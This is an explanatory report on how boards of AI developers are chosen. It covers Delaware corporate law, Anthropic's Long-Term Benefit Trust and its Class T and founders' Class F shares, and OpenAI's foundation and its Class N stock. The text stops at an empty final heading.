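# Independent trusts and nominating bodies for the boards of AI developers

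## How boards are chosen, and what an outside appointing body changes

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, the group of people with legal charge of the company. Two leading AI developers give all or most of that choice to another body. A trust elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A trust, foundation or other body with the legal power to elect or remove a company's directors is called an appointing body. Anthropic was already an established company when it added its appointing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), in 2023. OpenAI, by contrast, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and still controls it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

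Both arrangements keep shareholders but give special voting shares to unusual holders. The effect is easier to see by comparison with the ordinary rules, which are Delaware's because both companies are incorporated there.

### What a board does and how directors get their seats

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. In practice the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the senior executives, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for lay readers. The executives run the business. The board can also delegate its powers, within limits, to committees of its own members.

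By default, more than half of a board's directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a motion. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting, and three can carry a vote if only four or five attend. An appointing body that wants to be sure of the outcome needs a majority of the seats. This is only a rule of thumb, because a charter may give some directors more votes than others.

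Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share unless the charter sets another ratio. If a company goes too long without holding an election, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. The default method is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes take the seats. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* notes that a director can therefore win without a majority. When there are only as many candidates as seats, each needs just one vote in favour, so whoever drew up the list has in effect chosen the board.

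These defaults let a shareholder with 51% of the shares fill every seat, even if a single other shareholder holds the remaining 49%. A charter can soften this with cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on a few candidates. With five seats to fill, the 49% holder could then secure two.

Holders of a majority of the shares that can vote in a director's election can also remove that director without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if the board has staggered terms. The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them, since a director who is certain to keep the seat has little to fear from the people who chose them.

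An outside body can get the power to appoint directors through a charter provision that venture investors routinely use. A charter can give one class of shares the sole right to elect one or more directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Delaware law also lets trustees vote the shares they hold in trust. A trust or nonprofit that holds all the shares of such a class can therefore choose those directors without other shareholders' votes. Anthropic's Trust holds the Class T share, and OpenAI's foundation holds what the company calls Class N stock.

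### What directors owe, whoever chose them

Directors owe two fiduciary duties under Delaware law, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit rather than their own. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders and forbids them to use the position for personal gain. According to Delaware Corporate Law, directors must also, as part of this duty, make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them.

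Courts enforce both duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that an unconflicted majority of directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Breaching the duty of care generally requires gross negligence, and a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for it.

Under Delaware law, a director owes the same duties to the whole body of shareholders even if one group had the sole right to appoint that director. In a case that Mayer Brown (2026) describes, holders of a class of preferred shares had the right to appoint a director and argued that their director had to vote against deals that would hurt them. The court disagreed. Delaware does not generally recognise "constituency directors". Morris James, a Delaware law firm, traces the principle to a 1987 decision, *Phillips v. Insituform*.

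An appointing body cannot give its directors orders. A director elected by the Trust would risk a lawsuit by voting as the trustees wished when he or she believed the company's duties required otherwise. The trustees can choose people whose judgment they trust, and replace them if that trust proves misplaced. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust also has no direct power to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive; it would have to change the board and leave the dismissal to the new directors. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, thinks this is a real constraint. He notes that trustees who disagree with the directors must make the effort to remove them, and may be unable to remove a majority.

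### The public benefit corporation and its missing half

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

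The public benefit corporation form does give directors more discretion. Gadinis illustrates this with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, on Gadinis's account they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

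But the form protects directors who want to put the public first and does very little to make other directors do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, or to those whom the company's conduct affects. An informed, disinterested decision satisfies the balancing requirement unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The company must report on its progress every two years, but it reports to shareholders, against objectives and standards that the board picks. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

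Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's flotation. At that valuation, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. An investment fund could easily meet it, but someone harmed by an AI system who owns no shares could not bring such a suit.

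Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, argued in a 2015 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Dangers of Denial*, that under the state's corporation law "no constituency other than stockholders is given any power". Anthropic reasoned similarly when it announced the Trust. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so directors' strong incentives all favour shareholders' financial interests. The company argued that this matters most where a business can seriously harm people who never contracted with it, and that AI might do so on an unprecedented scale. Allowing directors to consider the public was not enough if nobody with power over them had a reason to care whether they did.

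Anthropic created what it calls "a different kind of stockholder", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's own. OpenAI's foundation is a charitable nonprofit, an older legal form. Its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public as beneficiaries. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is based on the Attorney General's power to supervise charitable assets.

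Anthropic writes that a majority of its board will have "accountability to the Trust", which means that the trustees can end a director's tenure. Directors do not have to obey the trustees, and owe them nothing beyond what they owe other shareholders.

### Four functions that people run together

Discussions of AI companies tend to use "oversight" for everything described so far. The word covers at least four jobs, which require different powers and amounts of time.

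Electing and removing directors is a legal power. Its holder uses it rarely, and the decisions are binding. Nominating means finding and proposing candidates, whom someone else accepts or rejects. Monitoring means gathering information on what the company does and judging it against a standard. It requires access and steady attention, and it changes nothing until someone acts on the findings. Advising means giving an opinion that the company may ignore.

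One body can do several of these. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it said the Trust both selects directors and advises the board and leadership. OpenAI's foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that monitors the whole enterprise and can also halt a model's release. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sits on that committee and on the foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

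| Body | Elects and removes directors | Nominates candidates | Monitors the company | Advises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Yes: three of seven seats outright, a fourth with the consent of the board's nominating committee | Yes, for those seats | In part: trustees can request information, some of which the company may withhold | Yes |
| OpenAI's foundation | Yes: appoints every director and can remove them | Can pick its own candidates; the company also has a nominating committee | Yes, through its safety committee | No separate role; most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
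| Board nominating committee | Not normally | Yes | No | Only on candidates |
| Board safety committee | No | No | Yes | Yes, to the full board |
| Outside advisory panel | No | No | Only what the company shows it | Yes |

The table puts the powers to elect and remove directors in one column, though who holds them can differ. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation's board "sole" authority to appoint the company's directors but doesn't use that word for removing them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that tracked OpenAI's restructuring, interprets this to mean that the foundation does not hold the power of removal alone.

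### Whether the body that appoints should also watch

The first two bodies in the table, unlike the others, raise the difficult question of whether a body that chooses directors should also monitor the company they direct. Two short arguments lead to opposite answers.

If a body appoints directors and also monitors them, any criticism of the directors when the company goes wrong reflects on the body that chose them. It therefore has a reason to read ambiguous evidence favorably, give the directors another year, or blame events. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The incentive is stronger when the same people sit on both bodies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so in judging that board they were largely judging themselves. On this argument, people who had no part in the appointments should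 do the monitoring.

The power of a body that appoints directors and then steps back depends on its ability to tell good directors from bad ones. To do that, it has to know what the directors knew, what they asked and what they let pass, and little of this is visible from outside the boardroom. Results are a poor substitute, especially for judging how well directors guard against rare disasters, which are the usual reason for having such a body. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful board has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of three years without an accident is 97% under the careful board and about 86% under the careless one. An appointing body that initially thought the two equally likely would, after three years without an accident, put the chance that it had the careful board at only 53%, which would give it little basis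 for deciding whether to re-elect the directors.

Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Trust's trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that they would mainly concern themselves with long-range issues and extreme events. A board's habits form in day-to-day decisions, and trustees who first look closely in an emergency will have to judge directors they have hardly seen at work, though the division of labour seems sensible. Closer involvement also has a drawback, because trustees who followed each decision and raised no objection would find it harder to condemn the directors for it afterwards.

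## Anthropic's trust and the share that elects a board majority

Anthropic planned for an appointing body from its first year. Its 2021 funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic says it spent the intervening two years looking for weaknesses in the legal design and considering candidates. The Trust is the version that came out of that work.

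### How the Class T stock works

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust. The charter reserves certain board seats for this class of shares to elect, which is a familiar legal provision. The stock carries no economic rights, so the Trust gains nothing when the company's value rises.

Class T also comes with "protective provisions", which require Anthropic to notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The provisions do not let the Trust veto these actions, but trustees who object can argue with the directors or replace some of them.

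The Trust's stated purpose limits what the trustees may do with the stock. They must use their powers so that Anthropic balances the interests of shareholders with those of everyone else, as a public benefit corporation is expected to. Trustees therefore could not properly elect directors who meant to disregard either group.

At the same time, as a concession, Anthropic created a new board seat for its Series C and later investors to fill, so that investors would keep a director of their own.

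The number of directors the Trust could elect was to grow as Anthropic passed milestones of time and funding, reaching a majority of the board within four years at the latest. Anthropic said it was going slowly because the structure was an experiment it might need to correct, and because it thought young companies often work best with few parties to consult. It expected outside checks to become more important as its effects on society grew.

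### From one seat in five to four in seven

In late 2023 the Trust could elect one of five directors and would eventually elect three, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic's announcement of the Trust gave no dates or funding totals for the steps in between. The only firm deadline was the four-year limit, which ends in 2027.

| Date | Event |
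|---|---|
| 2023 | The Trust has the right to elect one of five directors |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, joins as the Trust's choice |
| May 28, 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins as the Trust's choice |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins |
| April 14, 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins; Anthropic announces a Trust-appointed majority |
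| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves the board |
| 2027 | The four-year limit for a majority runs out |

Directors chosen by the Trust first held a majority of board seats about a year before the deadline, but almost three years after the charter amendment.

Anthropic did not explain the timing when it announced Narasimhan's appointment, but a few causes seem likely. A right to fill a seat does not oblige the Trust to fill it by a given day, and a careful search takes months. The Trust was also short of trustees. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, resigned before taking a US government post in April 2024, and his seat was still empty when *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discussed his departure. When the Trust reached its board majority two years later, it had three trustees, according to R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just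 hit majority control* (2026).

The size of the board probably mattered too. After Hastings joined, the board's five members were the Trust's two choices, the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. A third Trust-elected director would have had to replace one of the other three. Anthropic instead enlarged the board to seven. If the Trust filled both new seats, it could reach four of seven without anyone leaving.

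By R&D World's count in April 2026, Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with appointing only three directors: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. A majority of the seven-member board is four, so the Trust must also have appointed one of the other four members, but Anthropic had not said which. It was most likely Liddell, since the others were two co-founders and an investor who had been on the board for years.

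The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left the board. The Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. It kept the right to fill his seat, but until it did, its directors could not outvote the rest. KSL, reporting on Anthropic's stock market filing that October, mentions Narasimhan, Liddell and Hastings as directors and names no successor to Kreps. An appointing body with a majority of one can lose it when one of its directors resigns, and can regain it sooner if it has a candidate ready.

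The phase-in was supposed to strengthen the Trust's check on the company as the stakes rose, but Anthropic's value multiplied more than twentyfold while the Trust was still filling its seats. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion early in 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic appoints Netflix Chairman Reed Hastings to AI startup's board of directors*. By the listing in November 2026, its expected valuation was above $1.4 trillion, DT Next reported.

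### The founders' share

An American company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. The main part of the statement, the prospectus, tells investors what they are buying and who controls the company. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts that Anthropic prepared.

The first draft had no special share for the founders. The Trust would elect a majority of the board, and ordinary shareholders would presumably vote on everything else. A later amendment added the Class F share for Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders.

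News outlets reported the change before the filing was public. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that without such shares, the founders' economic stake would give them only a limited say once the company had public shareholders. On September 28, 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gave details from a copy of the draft filing. Anthropic published the filing in late October and listed on Nasdaq on November 19.

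Founders have good reason to arrange such control before a listing. Anthropic has already disclosed the Class F share, so anyone who buys its shares now has little ground to complain that the founders took something away. The Legal 500 contrasts Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to add similar control seven years after going public and ended up in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Anthropic also arranged to issue the share just before the offering so that it could use the stock exchange's exemptions for controlled companies from the first day.

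The final structure has five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* both describe:

- Class A is the stock that the public buys. It has economic rights and one vote per share.
- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. It has votes on a few matters and no economic rights.
- Class F is Founder LLC's single share. It has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no economic rights.
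- Class N is mainly for strategic business partners. It generally has no vote, and converts to Class A when the holder transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer.
- Class T is the Trust's single share. It elects and removes the Class T directors and has no economic rights.

Class N keeps large partners from gaining influence over the board through their investments. Google and Amazon hold it, according to a detailed review of the filing in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Employees receive Class E almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

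### How seven people direct half the vote

The Class F share's votes adjust so that it always has 50.1% of the total on general matters, however many Class A shares exist. If there are *N* Class A votes, the Class F share has *N* × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1.004*N*. Issuing new stock normally dilutes the voting power of existing holders, but Anthropic can issue any amount of Class A stock without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

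Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and a majority normally decides how to vote the share. Any four of the seven can therefore outvote every public shareholder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes, but the chief executive cannot do so alone. Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member of Founder LLC.

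If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC generally votes the share in the same proportions as the Class A holders, provided enough of those holders vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, for example, the Class F votes split the same way, so the public shareholders decide the result. With seven members, a yes-or-no vote can tie only if someone abstains, but if one founder left, the other six could divide evenly.

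The seven founders also hold Class A stock, about 1.7 billion shares in total according to figures in Financial Express. A companion article on insiders' holdings gives 6.63 billion Class A shares outstanding before the offering and another 801 million that Anthropic planned to issue, so the founders would hold roughly 23% of the enlarged total. If they voted all of these shares with the Class F share, they would have about 61% of the general vote. This is a slight overestimate because their holdings include some stock options.

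None of these votes count when the Trust elects a Class T director, so The Legal 500 is too broad in describing the Class F share as carrying 50.1% of "everything put to stockholders". The two special shares mostly apply to different questions, but some decisions involve both. Under Delaware law, for example, a merger normally needs the board's approval and then a shareholder vote. A united group of Trust-elected directors could refuse to approve a merger the founders wanted, and the founders could vote down one that those directors had approved.

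### Who controls each of the seven seats

| Seat | Who elects the director | Who can remove the director without cause | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second and third Class T seats | The Trust | The Trust | Nobody, while the Trust keeps its powers |
| Fourth Class T seat | The Trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | The Trust, under Delaware's default rule | The nominating committee |
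| Three general seats | Class A and Class F holders, voting together | The same holders | Founder LLC |

Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the votes, so it can fill all three general seats and remove whoever holds them. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the founders effectively control the appointment of these three directors. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi are the natural choices for the seats.

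After the listing, investors no longer have the right to fill the board seat that Anthropic created for them in 2023. Shareholders as a whole elect every director outside Class T, and Founder LLC has most of the votes. An investor can still sit on the board, but only if the founders agree.

The prospectus lists Narasimhan as a Class T director, one of those the Trust elects. The Trust chose Hastings in 2025, and Liddell probably holds another of its seats. The remaining Trust seat is the one Kreps left, which may have been filled since.

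The trustees own no Anthropic stock, but the directors they elect may, so the Trust's financial independence does not extend to those directors. Narasimhan holds 176,050 Class A shares, most of them through a company that he and his wife own and that invested about $10 million in Anthropic. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic expected before the listing, his shares were worth between $12.3 million and $13.7 million. That stake need not sway him, since he runs one of the world's largest drug companies.

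### The disputed fourth seat

The Trust fills the four Class T seats on Anthropic's seven-member board, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill one of them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is a member of that committee. News reports usually say that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors, which leaves out this condition.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told DT Next that a founder-controlled committee can "help overrule" one of the Trust's four appointments. This differs a little from a consent requirement, which lets the committee stop a candidate from taking the seat. Overruling an appointment could mean undoing it afterwards, and "help" suggests that the committee may need someone else to join it. thezvi also calls one Class T seat "trickier" than the others. On any of these readings, the Trust cannot count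 on getting its choice of fourth director if the founders object.

The Trust has a board majority only if it chooses the director for that seat. Trust-elected directors then outnumber the others four to three and can meet without them, since four directors make a quorum.

If the seat stays empty, each group has three directors. A tied motion fails, so either group can block the other. If the bylaws base the quorum on all seven seats, three directors are also too few for a quorum, and the founders' three could prevent a meeting by staying away. Deadlock favors the group that prefers the status quo, which is usually the one whose members run the company.

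The committee and the Trust might instead agree on a candidate. The Trust would then have three directors it had chosen freely and a fourth who owed the seat partly to the founders' approval. The fourth would have the deciding vote whenever the other six split evenly. That director might be fully independent, and could well side with the Trust's other choices on safety. But the trustees could not count on it, and they would need the committee's consent again for any replacement. If the founders could appoint their own candidate over the Trust's objection, the Trust's directors would be outnumbered four to three, but Fried does not describe such a power.

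The Trust-elected directors may have a defence, because boards normally decide who sits on their committees. If all four voted together, they could change the nominating committee's membership. They would have to do so before the fourth seat fell vacant, since they would then be one vote short. The defence would also fail if the charter or bylaws guaranteed the founders their places on the committee.

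Fried thinks the changes before the listing "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. That seems fair as long as the Trust and the founders agree, because the committee then has no reason to object to anyone. But in a serious dispute, the condition on the fourth seat would matter a great deal.

### How the Trust could reach the chief executive

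The Trust cannot itself dismiss any employee, including Dario Amodei and the president, and Anthropic's spokesperson said in 2023 that this would still be true after the Trust had elected most of the board. The trustees also cannot halt the release of a model or set a budget.

The trustees can work through the directors. If they concluded that Anthropic needed a new chief executive, they would first have to find out whether the Class T directors agreed. They could remove any who did not and elect replacements. They could fill three of the seats on their own authority, but would need the committee's consent to fill the fourth. The new board would then have to meet and vote.

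Dismissal takes four votes when all seven directors are present. If the Amodeis and Razavi opposed it, all four Class T directors would have to vote in favour, and the motion would fail if the fourth Class T seat were empty. If the Amodeis stay out of the meeting because of their personal interest in the outcome, three votes are enough. If the fourth Class T seat is also empty, the three remaining Class T directors need Razavi to attend to make a quorum.

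Amodei would not automatically leave the board if he lost his job as CEO. Founder LLC could keep him in one of the general seats, and he would have a say in that decision as long as he counted as a continuing founder. All seven founders, together with a majority of the shareholder vote, could also respond by dissolving the Trust.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after its main investor and its staff revolted. Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she could see it happening at Anthropic.

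Hadfield has the stronger argument on the legal question. Any ordinary board can dismiss a chief executive, and the Trust can now elect most of Anthropic's board, subject to the condition on the fourth seat. Israel could point out that Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's at the time, owed duties to shareholders, which makes a sudden dismissal on grounds of mission less likely, though still possible. The investor and staff pressure that brought Altman back would also be at least as strong at Anthropic, where NPR puts the combined equity of the 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion.

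There has been little sign of open conflict so far. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders helped them hold back Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, for several months in 2026. He added that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. It is harder to guess what the directors would do if a similar delay meant falling behind.

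### What happens when the Class F share lapses

The Class F share has no expiry date, but it depends on the founders' continued involvement. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares without payment. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

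The share would end no sooner than 540 days, or about a year and a half, after five of the seven founders had left. Founder control could become very concentrated before then. If only three members remained in Founder LLC, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

The Trust keeps its share even when the founders lose theirs. According to Libnanews, the Class A holders then decide general questions and elect the directors outside Class T. thezvi argues that the founders will largely run Anthropic until this happens and that the Trust will run it afterwards. The claim about the Trust is too simple, since it still would not manage the company and Class A holders would still vote independently on three seats. But those votes would be spread among many investors, who find it harder to act together than the seven founders, who are colleagues.

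KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and one group up for election each year. With seven seats, that presumably means groups of two, two and three. Staggered boards like this were once a common defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two annual elections to replace a majority. Most large American companies have since switched to electing every director annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders.

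Anthropic's staggered terms add little protection while the Class T share exists, because someone who bought every Class A share could still elect only three of the seven directors. The staggered terms would matter much more if the Trust lost its share, because a buyer could then fill every seat.

Staggered terms could also make it harder for the Trust to remove directors, because Delaware's default rule requires cause for removal when a board is staggered. Under that rule, trustees who regretted a choice might have to wait up to three years to correct it. The longer terms make little difference to the Trust if Anthropic's charter preserves the Trust's power to remove Class T directors at will.

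Anthropic has also planned for the possibility of someone else acquiring the Class T share. Even if the new holder had no commitment to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose, though these would bind them only loosely.

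## OpenAI's foundation and its power over every board seat

Unlike Anthropic's Trust, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business from the start. In 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. The foundation's current power over the board resulted from OpenAI's later negotiations with two state attorneys general.

### How the nonprofit kept control

From 2019 to 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the for-profit subsidiary directly, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. The nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of the business, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but it had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

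In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation take over the business. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and spent its money on health, education and science, with no special power over who sat on the board. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and worked on it with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both supervise the nonprofit as a charity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited discussions with both offices and with civic leaders.

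OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap and received 26% of the company's ordinary equity, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

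Some critics thought the foundation had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the foundation with more than half of the shares. OpenAI points out that the foundation also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the 2025 price would value the company at over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation could receive under the warrant.

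OpenAI's foundation, unlike Anthropic's Trust, gains a great deal when the company's value rises. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the foundation's warrant rewards speed when caution would serve the public better. This seems reasonable, because the warrant pays nothing for moderate success and a lot for enormous success, which makes gambles more attractive. The foundation's 26% stake partly offsets this, since an accident that ruined the company would also ruin the foundation's endowment.

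### What the Class N stock does

The foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, and doesn't depend on the size of its economic stake. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as the foundation holds that stock.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the foundation cannot dismiss more than a third of the board (three directors on a board of nine) in any twelve months.

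If every share carries one vote and the holdings are those of October 2025, shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the foundation's wishes would need about 90% of the shares it does not own to reach the required two-thirds. They could not succeed without Microsoft, because the remaining shareholders together hold only 47% of all shares. Even if they removed a director they thought too devoted to the mission, the foundation would choose the replacement and could pick someone with the same views.

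The company also needs the foundation's written approval for several changes that could weaken the foundation's position, including changing the company's stated mission, selling the company or its material assets, issuing more Class N stock, and creating other shares that vote on the election of directors (with an exception for some Class B common stock). It also needs the foundation's agreement to amend its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

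The foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, or a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. The memorandum does not explicitly grant the attorney general a veto, so one who objected might have to go to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

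### What the attorneys general required

Bonta's terms, in a signed memorandum, are nearly identical to those in Jennings's formal statement of no objection. Jennings took part because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

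The strongest term covers safety and security issues, on which the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. On every other subject they balance the two, as in any public benefit corporation, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for leaving out subjects such as lobbying. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a later update that OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety decisions. The date of a model's release, for example, could be a commercial matter or a safety matter, and whoever classifies it also decides whether shareholders' interests count.

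The attorneys general required a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have a relationship that could compromise their judgment. Only they may sit on the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees. The chair of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second foundation director had to be off it too.

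The company's board itself decides whether a director's outside interests are a problem, and advocates doubt it will be strict. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's assessment from October 2026, notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and that another director, Adam D'Angelo, holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about David Vélez and Robin Vince, two newer directors whose companies are OpenAI customers. The ties of Taylor and D'Angelo look more substantial than Vince's, since one software supplier is unlikely to matter much to BNY, the large financial company he runs.

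The memorandum also requires members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law alone would not require.

These terms give the attorneys general some influence over who sits on the company's board. The foundation's directors could breach their duties to the mission and the public by appointing people who undermine the mission, or by failing to remove them. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could then intervene.

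### Who sits on the two boards

The foundation had eight directors at the recapitalisation. It added Vince and Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, in July 2026, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in September.

| Where they sit | Directors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both boards | Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman (the company's chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | 9 |
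| Foundation board only | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | 2 |
| Company board only | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has announced | 0 |

The share of foundation directors who also sit on the company's board has fallen slightly, from seven of eight (88%) to nine of eleven (82%). All nine of the company's directors appear to also be directors of the foundation, which appoints them.

OpenAI had one year, until late October 2026, to name a second foundation-only director. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had still not named one after ten months. Christiano's appointment on September 9 came about seven weeks before the deadline.

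Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two foundation directors who are not on the company's board. Under California's memorandum, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair will serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the original seven should have left the company's board. OpenAI's description of a director who would "transition" suggests that it once planned this. If "current" means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise severe, accepts that he qualifies.

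Choosing a newcomer made little difference to the overlap between the boards. If an existing director had moved instead, eight of ten foundation directors would have sat on both. Christiano is also well placed to disagree with his colleagues. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

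### When appointers appoint themselves

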